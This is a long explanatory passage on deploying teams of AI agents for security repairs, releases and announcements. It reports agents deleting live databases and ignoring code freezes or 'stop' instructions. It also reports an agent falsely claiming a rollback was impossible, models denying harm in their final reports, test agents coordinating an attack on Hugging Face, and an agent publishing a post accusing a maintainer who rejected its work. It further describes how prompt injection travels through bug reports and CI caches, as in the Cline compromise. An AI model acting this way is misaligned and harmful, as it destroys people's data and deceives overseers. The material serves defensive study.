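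Microsoft also tested MDASH on a private device driver with 21 planted flaws, and it found them all without raising any false alarms. In old versions of two Windows components, it rediscovered 96% of 28 past flaws in one and all seven in the other. These results probably overstate the system's ability. The driver test was a single run on an exercise from Microsoft's job interviews. Microsoft had also built the agents by studying past vulnerabilities and their patches, so the old cases may not have been a fully independent test.

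Outside experts have checked a much larger set of findings. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives an update on a programme that uses the company's Claude Mythos Preview model to find flaws in important software. In open-source projects, the model flagged 6,202 possible flaws that it rated high or critical in severity. By 22 May, six security firms, with a little help from Anthropic, had examined 1,752 of them. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. About 28% of those examined were real but less serious than the model had estimated.

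Repairs were much slower. Maintainers had patched 75 of the estimated 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, finds "something fishy about the data" and objects that Anthropic will not release the details. Anthropic says the details would help attackers before users have installed the patches. This is a good reason, but outsiders still cannot check how representative the 1,752 findings were.

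Other agents write the repairs. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that uses a debugger and programs that trace how data moves through code. In one case, a crash report pointed to a memory overflow, but the real fault was in how the program tracked nested elements in a document. A language-model critic compares the code before and after each patch, and CodeMender revises the patch if the critic finds unintended changes. In its first six months, CodeMender contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects, and human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it.

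In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, a service that feeds programs generated inputs until one of them causes a crash. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, explain that scanners made only of agents often raise many false alarms, whereas OSS-Fuzz raises almost none because it reports actual crashes. The system then tests each patch in an isolated environment to confirm that the code builds, the crash no longer occurs and existing functions still work. For now, it repairs only memory faults in C and C++ programs. It would not find the reusable reset link, because using the link twice to change a password doesn't cause a crash. Kilian and Ingram do not report how many patches were wrong.

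### From a bug report to the release agent

Suppose the password-reset company adds a triage agent that reads bug reports from a public form, sorts them and writes summaries for the planner. A stranger reports that reset emails arrive late and adds text telling the agents that an unreviewed change is an approved fix. This is prompt injection, because the triage agent lets the report direct the team's work instead of treating it only as material to sort.

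The triage agent's summary now mentions an approved fix that is ready to go live. The planner reads it and creates a release task. When the task reaches the release agent, nothing in it shows that it originated with the stranger. The release agent has a request from the planner, which is normally a good reason to act, and unlike the stranger, it has access to the live site. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has less.

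The release agent trusts the message partly because its builders designed it to. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), agents typically carry out an orchestrator's instructions without independently verifying them. An attacker does not need access to the team's internal messages, because the misled agent passes the text on in its ordinary output. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) adds that an approving agent may treat an earlier agent's confidence score as independent validation, even if the score is based on the same false claim. If all the agents share one conversation history, one injection reaches all of them.

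A model has no firm boundary between instructions and data. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Programmers can now prevent SQL injection, a similar attack on databases, by making the database treat a user's input purely as data. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have as complete a fix.

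Having a second agent read the same bug report is a weak defence, because text written to mislead language models may well mislead both agents. Attackers can also reword the text until it gets past both, and rewording will get many attacks past a filter that blocks known phrases. A reviewer later in the chain has even less information to judge from, because it sees only the summary.

### Testing the defences

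In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) compared a reviewing agent's judgement with a fixed check that text could not manipulate. They passed each of 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, from a supervisor to a researcher, a validator and an executor that could change an email database. The agents that used a language model ran on gemma4:31b. In the protected version, the executor needed a signed approval, and a separate program checked the action against a written policy.

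In one attack, the experimenters replaced the validator with a program that forged approvals. Every unsafe task went ahead without the protections, including a message signature and a policy check, and none did with them, even though the fake validator still approved everything. When the attacker held the signing key, the policy check stopped the attack by itself, but the signature by itself did not. A signature can show where a message came from but not whether the action is allowed.

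The perfect result shows that the software enforced its policy, but writing a good policy is a separate problem. The first policy came from the same labels the experimenters used for scoring. A second, hand-written policy worked equally well, but it also matched those labels on all 60 tasks. A real company's policy will have gaps.

In the other attack, the researcher agent retrieved a document with a fabricated approval and summarised it for the validator. The validator approved none of the unsafe tasks, but the false approval made it so cautious that it also blocked 49% of the legitimate ones. An extra agent that removed such claims from the summary reduced this to 7%. The validator then approved about 4% of the unsafe tasks, but the fixed policy check stopped them.

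Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tried 14 kinds of attack on six agents that analysed financial documents. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all much older than current models, and reported the highest success rate among the three. The table shows the success rate for each attack route.

| Defence | User's request | Documents and tool results | Messages between agents | Manipulating the orchestrator |
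|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with a record of origin | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Checking and filtering text at each agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Limiting each role's tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Watching for unusual communication | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four defences | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The paper reports an overall fall from 31.2% to 4.2%, although the figures in the bottom row average about 3.2%. Signing messages had a surprisingly large effect, given that a misled agent can still sign its own misleading message. The record of who contributed to each message may explain part of that effect.

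The defences added 225 milliseconds to a job that took 4.8 seconds. False alarms could be a bigger problem. The text filter wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless input, and a typical job involved 15 messages. If the errors are independent, about 29% of harmless jobs of that length would have at least one message flagged. Each kind of attack came from a fixed set of 50 texts, but Paul and Nandy cite a review in which attackers who adapted to the latest defences succeeded more than 85% of the time.

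### The compromised Cline release

On 21 December 2025 the maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, set up Claude to sort the project's bug reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger Claude by opening a report, and Claude could run commands. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), Claude could read the project's code but not change it. But the job that ran Claude shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published a test version every night. An attacker who misled Claude could plant files in the cache, and the nightly job would then run the attacker's code with access to Cline's publishing credentials.

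The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and described it in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). When Khan tested it on a copy of the project, Claude followed the planted instructions every time. The credentials for nightly test releases could also publish the main version of Cline, so keeping them separate gave little protection.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January, tried three more times to reach Cline, and made it public on 9 February. Cline removed the triage agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes Cline's command-line program, and a management page misleadingly showed that no tokens were active. The next day, someone told Khan anonymously that they had working credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all.

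On 17 February somebody used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0, which matched the previous version except that it also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. Developers downloaded it about 4,000 times in eight hours, according to a blog post quoted in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). Cline found no malicious code and no theft of user data, but the intruder could have used the same token to publish malicious code.

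Neither Cline nor Khan can prove how the intruder got the token. Khan writes that the person "presumably" exploited the same flaw. The nightly job failed in suspicious ways between 31 January and 3 February, which suggests that someone had tampered with the cache. A timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) shows that an account whose name resembled that of an official GitHub account opened and closed a series of test reports, ending on 31 January. This evidence fits Khan's explanation but is circumstantial.

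If that explanation is right, the attack travelled through the cache to an ordinary publishing program and needed neither a misleading summary nor a second agent. Builders who separate two agents therefore have to separate their shared files and caches as well as their messages.

### Defences and their costs

David C recommends a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista. While a model processes text from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. In a team, the rule must also apply to any agent that receives the text from another agent. If the triage agent's summary includes a stranger's words, the planner that reads it should have no more power over the live site than the stranger does.

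GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a design that **separates reading from acting**. The agent can read the project but has no passwords and cannot change anything directly. It records its proposed changes as requests, and ordinary programs check them after it has finished. These programs can, for example, limit the agent to three pull requests or remove web addresses and passwords from its text. A separate job with its own permissions then applies the changes that pass. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes a further automatic check for injection and malicious code.

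The separation makes agents less useful. GitHub acknowledges a trade-off, because coding agents need compilers and other tools, but each added tool can give a misled agent access to more. An agent also cannot see the result of a change until someone applies it, so some jobs will need several runs.

**Structured data** reduces what an injection can carry from one agent to another. The triage agent could choose the affected page and the type of fault from fixed lists, then add the report's number, which would leave no field for the stranger's claim of approval. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a draft from October, applies the idea to actions. An agent must declare each action in a set format, and another part of the system carries it out.

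A fixed format also loses details that the coder may need to reproduce a fault. The coder could read the original report instead, as long as it has no access to the live site. An attacker can still influence the choices in the form, perhaps by making a minor fault look urgent. The release program should therefore check a protected record for the security reviewer's approval of the exact version, and ignore any approval that arrives in a message.

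Government guidance supports most of these measures. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends separate Orchestrator, Reader and Actuator roles. It also applies **least privilege** over time by checking permissions afresh for every request, because an agent that checks only at start-up may act on permission it no longer has. Someone has to keep the rules up to date, and rules that are too strict will block legitimate work.

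The guidance also suggests that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person approve high-stakes actions as well. Approval by several agents gives little protection from prompt injection if they all read the same hostile text. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive information, which is much more cautious than what many companies that sell or use teams of coding agents do.

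Another recommendation is to use **short-lived credentials** that expire when a job ends. Cline's exposed npm token still worked eight days after the company first tried to revoke it. Cline no longer uses long-lived npm tokens, and its publishing job now authenticates through an identity service each time it runs. Every release therefore depends on that service, and an attacker who controls the publishing job could still use a credential before it expires.

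Cline also publishes **signed releases**, each with a record that links it to the source code version and the publishing run that produced it. Someone who published from another computer with a stolen token could not produce a valid record, but this protects users only if they or their installation software check for one. A valid record also doesn't prove that the code is safe, because an attacker could use a poisoned cache to change the program while the genuine job is building it. Cline has therefore stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials, which Khan had recommended even though it adds a few minutes to each build.

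## Letting agents deploy code

The person who published the altered version of Cline needed a stolen token, but a release agent already has valid credentials, so an ordinary mistake can do similar damage without an attacker. On a live system, a fault affects customers immediately, the harmful step may finish before anyone reads the first alert, and there may be no way to restore what the agent destroyed.

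### Which actions a company can undo

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by how reversible they are. An R0 action, such as reading a file, changes nothing. After an R1 action, the agent can restore the earlier state exactly. An R2 action may leave some difference behind, but a known step can correct it with a limited amount of work. Recovery from an R3 action requires a person, an outside organisation or an unpredictable amount of work. Nothing can reverse an R4 action, such as sending a private document to a stranger.

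An agent can exactly undo a change only if someone saved the full earlier state, the agent can restore it without someone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public message doesn't undo it because outsiders may already have seen or acted on it.

The classes don't measure how serious a mistake is, so a builder also has to ask how many people an action affects and how quickly. This table applies all three questions to actions that the password-reset company's agents might take.

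| Action | Class | People affected | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the private test copy of the site | R1, if the agent saved the old version | Nobody outside the company | Seconds |
| Release a new version to 1% of customers | R2 | One customer in 100 | Minutes |
| Release it to everyone | R2 | Every customer | Minutes |
| Revoke a key that the live site needs | R3 | Every customer, if the site stops working | Seconds |
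| Delete the live database | R3 if someone else holds a copy, otherwise R4 | Everyone with an account | Seconds |
| Email every customer | R4 | Every customer | Minutes |

Waghmare and Sufi classify each action on the assumption that it works as intended. If a reset link is faulty, restoring the old version of the site does not return accounts stolen through the link. People can also disagree about the right class. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the project's draft ratings with help from an AI, 75 stayed the same and 67 went up. Some disagreements were about whether outsiders might notice a change and who could reverse it.

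### PocketOS, April 2026

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Jer Crane describes an incident on Friday 24 April at his small company, PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. A single coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It found that two credentials did not match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a storage disk at the hosting company Railway.

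The agent needed a token to do that and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway a single request, which deleted the volume in nine seconds. The volume held the live database and the backups that PocketOS could see.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with narrower access. Crane says PocketOS created the token only to add and remove web domains and did not know it could delete data. Crane also says every Railway token has full power over an account. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that narrower tokens existed, but that this one had the broadest of four levels of access. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Both agree that the token permitted the deletion and that Railway's software carried out the request without asking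 for confirmation.

Railway gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to change their mind, but it offered no such delay for deletions through the API, its interface for software. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and in *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway support thread, an employee explained that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent.

The newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether the data was recoverable, but it later recovered it. Railway keeps offsite copies for disasters, and Abdelwahab explains that the deletion request had made still-available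 backups look unavailable. The deletion was therefore an R3 action, although it looked like R4 for at least a day.

Crane asked the agent for an explanation, and it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also listed the safety rules it had broken. This "confession" is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can produce a plausible explanation from the conversation whether or not it is true. Crane draws the sounder conclusion that written instructions to an agent are advice and that the systems it can reach have to enforce the limits.

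### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the code, and had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. But the agent ran commands that deleted the live site's database, which was also being used for development.

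The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote in a post quoted by LatestLY. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. According to Fortune (2025), he announced separate databases for development and live use, a better rollback system and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

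In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested whether the shared database could explain the deletion. They built a small offline project in which a user reports a broken search feature during a code freeze. The project's tests rebuild a table in the live database, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes 1,206 records. A second version is identical except that its tests use a temporary database. Five recent models wiped the live records in about half of their sessions with the first version and in none of the 15 sessions with the second.

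This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers had to fill in details missing from the public reports. The product around the model may matter too. When Wang and colleagues ran the same test in Codex and Claude Code, both agents asked for permission, and none of the six sessions caused harm.

### Amazon, December 2025

The Financial Times report *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people familiar with the events, who said that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had let its coding agent Kiro make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted one customer service for 13 hours. The newspaper also reported at least one other outage involving Amazon's AI tools.

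Amazon disputes much of this. It blames "user error", meaning a role set up with the wrong access, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon calls the claim of a second event "entirely false". It has since required a colleague's review before anyone gets access to production.

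The two explanations of the December event are compatible. A role with too much access made the deletion possible, and an agent may still have chosen to delete. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* summarises reporting that Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change, but had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. Amazon's statement does not describe what Kiro did, so outsiders cannot tell how much the agent contributed. The December interruption is separate from a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 that disrupted Snapchat and Fortnite. Amazon blamed that outage on a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

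### What a reviewing agent would have seen

All three accounts describe a single agent. A reviewer that reads pull requests probably would not have helped. PocketOS's agent deleted the volume with a command, so there was no pull request to read. In Wang and colleagues' version of the Replit case, the coder causes the damage by running the tests before it asks for a review. The reviewer would then receive a harmless repair to a search feature. Amazon had an approval step, but the agent's permissions apparently let it act without approval.

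A reviewer can stop actions like these only if the software holds the command until the reviewer approves it. The reviewer also needs enough information to judge the command. The request that destroyed PocketOS's database identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, and nothing in the request showed that the volume held live data. A second agent reading it could easily have made the same guess about staging as the first.

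### Counts of incidents and their limits

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed count of incidents. They collected 253 that became public between January 2025 and October 2026, and 199 met their criteria. Of these, 72 caused harm outside a test or demonstration, and 62 of the 72 involved no attacker. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target (23 cases) and having unchecked authority (21).

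*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, from 2022 to September 2026, and a wider range of systems, including some robots and vehicles. Of its 487 records, 92 describe failures without an attacker, and 87 of those failures harmed someone. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, which counts 188 cases of damage without an attacker, also comes from a company that sells such products, Cyera.

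*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examines 547 safety failures of coding agents that people reported on GitHub. The researchers rated 326 of them high or critical severity, and 31.1% involved data loss. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, adds that the 547 failures came from 16,586 reports and that over 65% happened during bug fixing or setup.

These figures can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many jobs the agents did. Wang and colleagues' 72 harmful incidents would mean harm about once in 1,400 jobs if the agents did 100,000 jobs, but once in 1.4 million if they did 100 million. The catalogues also overlap, so adding them together would count the Replit deletion more than once. Companies have reasons to keep their failures quiet. Deletions that a safeguard blocked rarely make the news, so nobody can tell from the counts which safeguards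 work. For 390 of their 487 records, Kumar and colleagues found no information in the sources about how safeguards performed.

Some reports misstate the agent's role. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of a finished television season. Wang and colleagues checked the story and found that the Swedish broadcaster's own investigation had blamed human error. They corrected details in 76 of their 253 records.

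Their replications are better evidence about causes than the counts are. Across 108 rebuilt cases, the five models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions, but in at most 1% in versions without the suspected cause. The researchers chose these situations because an agent had already failed in them, so the rates don't apply to ordinary work. No model reproduced the mistake in 12 of the cases, including a version of the Kiro deletion. The public reports describe little of what led up to that deletion, so the failure to reproduce it doesn't show that the reports were false.

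### Controls before the action

**Separate test and production access** would have stopped the Replit deletion command at the live database. PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but the separation was only partial because its agent could read a file containing a token that worked on live data. Least privilege would have required keeping that token where the agent could not read it. Amazon's case shows another gap, because an agent with an engineer's permissions can do whatever the engineer can.

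Replit now prevents its agent from modifying the live database. However, when a user publishes an application, Replit repeats on the live database any changes the agent made to the structure of the development database, including deletions of columns and tables. A mistake in the development database can therefore still destroy live data at the next release.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, checks on tools, such as lists of permitted actions and limited credentials, kept harm to 2–5% of sessions. When the researchers changed the form of the harmful action to get past a check, harm rose to 10–43%, depending on the model. A rule that blocks one deletion command may miss another command with the same effect.

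A **preview of effects** shows what a command will change before it runs. For PocketOS, it could have shown the agent that the volume's identifier referred to the live database and its backups. Railway already offered such previews on its website for many changes, but the agent used the API and never saw one.

The wording of a preview greatly affects how often agents cause harm. Wang and colleagues took the replications in which each model most often caused harm, at rates of 85% to 98%, and added a note to the agent's tool results. When the note stated both the hazard and its consequence, such as that the tests would erase the live database, harm fell to one session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the other models. Harm was 58% to 82% when the note stated only the hazard, and 67% to 80% when it repeated the user's rule. The last result supports Crane's view of written instructions.

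A preview does little to prevent harm when an agent understands the danger and continues. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did this in 22 of the 49 harmful sessions the researchers examined, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 15 of 49. For these models, the software has to refuse or hold the command.

A **deletion delay** hides deleted data immediately but keeps it for a fixed period. Railway now applies its 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API, and also delays the deletion of backups. With this delay, PocketOS could have restored its own data within minutes of noticing the deletion. Its customers' system would still have been broken until then, and a deletion that nobody notices for three days becomes permanent.

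The delay also covers only deletions. An agent can destroy data by overwriting it, for example by setting every customer's email address to the same value. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, a database saved such changes immediately, so a later command to cancel them had no effect. The researchers could restore the old values because they had saved a copy first. An agent that changes live records should also save the old values before changing them.

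### Limiting a bad release

A **staged release** gives a new version to a few users and widens access only if nothing breaks. Neither the PocketOS nor the Replit incident involved a release, and deleting a single disk cannot be tested on a small part first. At Amazon, it might have helped if Kiro had recreated one small part of the environment and waited for that part to work before deleting the rest.

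The password-reset company would benefit more. Suppose it has 50,000 customers and gives the new feature to 500 of them. A fault that stops every reset will show up quickly, with at most 500 people affected. A rarer fault may not show up at all. If it affects one reset in 1,000 and each of the 500 customers resets a password once, the chance of seeing it even once is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

With 5,000 resets, the chance rises to over 99%. These figures assume that the fault occurs at random and that someone notices when it does. A reset link that works twice produces no error message, so the company could widen the release to everyone without learning about the flaw.

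A **feature flag** is a switch inside the deployed program that turns one feature on or off without a new release. If customers report stolen accounts, the company can switch off the reset page in seconds and leave the rest of the site running. A flag would not have interrupted any of the three incidents, since none arose from a feature that somebody could switch off. Switching a feature off also doesn't recall emails it has already sent or undo database changes it needed. The release agent's permission to use the switch deserves some thought, because an agent that can turn a feature off to limit damage can usually turn it on for everyone.

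**Automatic rollback** returns a system to its earlier version when a measurement such as the share of failed logins crosses a limit. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a team of agents that repairs live cloud services. Separate agents detect a problem, diagnose it and attempt a repair, and an undo agent can reverse the attempt. The decision to reverse it can draw on evidence such as whether alerts have cleared and the service is healthy.

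In the Replit case, a working rollback existed, but the agent said it did not. Software that offered the rollback directly to Lemkin would have interrupted the incident, because he would not have had to rely on the agent's description of the product. An automatic rollback would have needed a measurable trigger, such as a sudden fall in the number of records.

Restoring an earlier version can erase good work done since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a later edit by someone else, and then restored the original. This erased the later edit in all eight tests. A method that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In a similar test, removing a table that an agent had created returned the database to its original state, but also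 deleted a row that someone had since added. A company that restores yesterday's database could lose this morning's orders in the same way.

### Recovering, recording and stopping

**Independent backups** are copies that the agent's credentials cannot delete. PocketOS's backups were on the same volume as its database, so one request made both unavailable. A recent copy stored with another company would have shortened the recovery from days to the time needed to copy the data back.

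A backup restores only the data that existed when it was made. A company that backs up once a day can lose up to 24 hours of bookings, and PocketOS initially lost three months of them. If the company keeps working before the lost data is recovered, it also has to combine the old and new records. PocketOS's customers were already using the three-month-old copy when Railway recovered the original, so any bookings they had entered in the copy would have had to be added to the original. Backups also don't help when a stranger has copied the data.

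**Action logs** record each command, the credential it used and the result. They would not have prevented any of the three deletions, but they would have made the aftermath easier to understand. Crane had to ask the agent what it had done, and Lemkin received a false answer about the rollback. Wang and colleagues found that final messages omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna. The software should therefore write the log and keep it where the agent cannot edit it. A log doesn't show why a model chose a command, and it doesn't contain the deleted data unless someone has arranged to save that too.

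A **stop command** ends an agent's work and cancels its access. It could not have saved PocketOS's database, because no person reacts to an unexpected request in nine seconds. It is more useful against a long series of actions, especially by many agents at once. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of tens of thousands of agents in environments that should have been isolated. According to an investigation that Wang and colleagues summarise, about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages on a board that one agent had opened, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face reported that the intrusion spread through several of its internal systems over a weekend, so anyone watching the agents would have had time to stop them.

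A dependable way to stop an agent has to work outside the model, by ending the agent's processes and revoking its credentials, because the agent may keep working after a user types "stop". Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a user wrote "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and a Cursor agent acknowledged the message and then ran more commands. The stop also has to cancel jobs that the agent has already handed to other systems, since a cloud provider may continue a deletion after the agent that requested it has been shut down.

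Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can make things worse. If someone had halted Kiro between deleting the environment and recreating it, the service would have stayed down until engineers rebuilt the environment. For a job like that, it is safer to build the replacement first, check that it works, move customers to it, and delete the old environment last.

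## Letting agents publish material

Once the password reset is live, the team still has to announce it to customers, and the announcement needs checks of its own.

### A team for the announcement

The company gives the announcement to five agents. A researcher collects facts from the specification, the test results and the deployment log, and a writer turns them into an email. A fact-checker compares each claim with the evidence. An editor makes the text clear and decides what to leave out. A publisher sends the approved version, a task it takes over from the release agent.

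Mediahuis, which publishes about 25 European news titles, is trying a similar arrangement for routine news. In *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out ‘first-line’ news reporting*, Tobitt describes agents that choose stories, write them, find pictures, and check facts and legal risks. A person reviews and publishes each story. The company called the early results very encouraging but gave no figures.

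Suppose the reset page goes live for everyone on Tuesday morning, and the draft email begins, "You can now reset your own password from the login page." The fact-checker tries the page and confirms that it works. At noon the share of failed logins rises, and an automatic rollback removes the feature. At two o'clock the publisher sends the email to 50,000 customers. Every sentence reads well and was true when the fact-checker saw it, but customers now look for a page that no longer exists.

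Another agent reading the same draft would not catch this, because the draft has not changed. The publisher has to repeat the test on the live site just before sending the email, and hold it if the test fails.

### Why text is harder to check than code

Few claims can be tested that way. The same email might say that hundreds of customers asked for the feature, or quote the head of support. To check those statements, the fact-checker has to find the support desk's records, or a message in which the head of support used those words, and judge whether they match the email.

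Numbers calculated from data are a partial exception. *Data Journalist Agent* (Lin, El and colleagues, 2026) describes Data2Story, a virtual newsroom of seven agents. One agent, the Inspector, links nearly every sentence in an article to the code or web page behind it, so that another program can repeat the calculation. The researchers point out that this makes a claim traceable but does not guarantee that it is correct. A sound calculation from a faulty dataset would still pass. Of 53 people who compared one of the system's articles with a human-written one, 39 preferred the agents' version, but they were rating the articles as readers, not checking the facts.

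A fact-checker may also rely on the writer's source. If the researcher wrongly notes that reset links last an hour, the writer will repeat the mistake, and a fact-checker that compares the email with those notes will approve it, even if the writer and fact-checker run on different models. *CompareDR* (2026), a method for comparing AI-written research reports, addresses this by requiring separate verdicts on whether the cited source supports each claim and whether all the available evidence does.

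Careful editing does not always remove such errors. *I wrote The Future of Truth* (Rosenbaum, 2026) describes a book that still contained 26 faulty quotations, some invented by AI, after five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes.

Finally, people can copy a text before its publisher withdraws it. A company can replace faulty code on its own servers, but it can't replace the copies of an announcement in inboxes, archives and other people's articles.

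### Checking claim by claim

A fact-checking agent starts by extracting the claims from a draft. Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, a test of how well AI models answer questions about the news, keep a claim only if it makes sense on its own, is specific enough to check, contains a single assertion and preserves the original meaning. The agent then looks for a source for each claim, compares the two, and flags anything the source does not fully support. For the announcement, the results might be:

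| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can reset a password from the login page | A test of the live site just before sending | False since the rollback |
| The link expires after thirty minutes | The specification and the tester's results | Supported |
| Hundreds of customers asked for the feature | Support records, which show 140 requests | Partly supported |
| The head of support called it "our most requested feature" | No message or recording with these words | Unsupported |

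A quotation marked "unsupported" may still be accurate, because the head of support may have said it in a meeting. The writer should ask the head of support or delete the quotation. The agent also needs a separate verdict for sources it cannot open, because being unable to open a source is not evidence for or against the claim.

Simple versions of this method do badly on difficult material. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested four existing checkers on 621 claims from AI-written research reports. The checkers judged only 52.5% to 58.5% of the claims correctly. They relied on short extracts from search results and often rejected a claim when they found no match. The researchers' own agent, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, searches widely, and then looks for specific details in each document. It scored 83.4% with the same model as the other checkers,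 GPT-4.1, and 87.2% with GPT-5.

With GPT-4.1, each claim cost $1.16 to check. Checking ten related claims together reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim, but accuracy fell to 76.3%. The comparison may favour DeepFact-Eval because experts had revised the benchmark's answers after seeing DeepFact-Eval's arguments.

People also struggle to judge claims without help. Huang and colleagues hid 143 claims with known answers among the others, and specialists working alone judged only 60.8% correctly, although the reports were in their own fields. After three rounds in which they reviewed agents' verdicts and evidence, they judged 90.9% correctly. Some of this improvement may have come from seeing the same claims again. But in one round, experts corrected their mistakes on 32 claims after seeing an agent's evidence, while a wrong agent misled them on only four. This supports having an agent gather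 the evidence and a person judge it.

News is harder to judge because whether a claim counts as true often depends on how strict the checker is. Wilde and colleagues found that experienced fact-checkers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Many of their disagreements were about questions such as whether the evidence justified the words "most states". An AI checker with web access had an average F1 score of 69% against the experts' final verdicts, and it often flagged claims they had accepted. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 of these disputed flags and found that 60% were correct or at least arguable.

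Even a low error rate per claim can leave many texts with at least one error. According to the AI checker, an average of 4.3% of the claims in Claude Opus 4.7's answers about the news were false. Each answer contained about 17 claims, and 41.1% of the answers had at least one false claim, compared with 8.9% of GPT-5.5's answers. However, the checker ran partly on GPT-5.5, so it may have missed some of that model's mistakes.

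To reduce errors, a builder also needs to know which agent introduces them. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared each agent's output with the material it had received in three open-source research systems. In NVIDIA's AI-Q, only 3.8% of the extracts taken from single documents had a fault, compared with 70.8% of the sentences in the researcher agent's notes. Yet 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator, the agent that assembled the reports. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements its material did not support, and the rest were citation faults.

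Hirsch and colleagues then told the orchestrator not to use uncited information, and replaced the researcher's notes with the original extracts. These changes raised the share of claims supported by their citations by 5%. The breakdown of errors is approximate, because a model classified them, and its labels matched people's on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences. The lesson for the announcement is to give the writer the tester's actual results as well as the researcher's summary.

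### Three publishing failures

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, closed the pull request. The project requires a person to be involved in new contributions and had reserved this task for beginners. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

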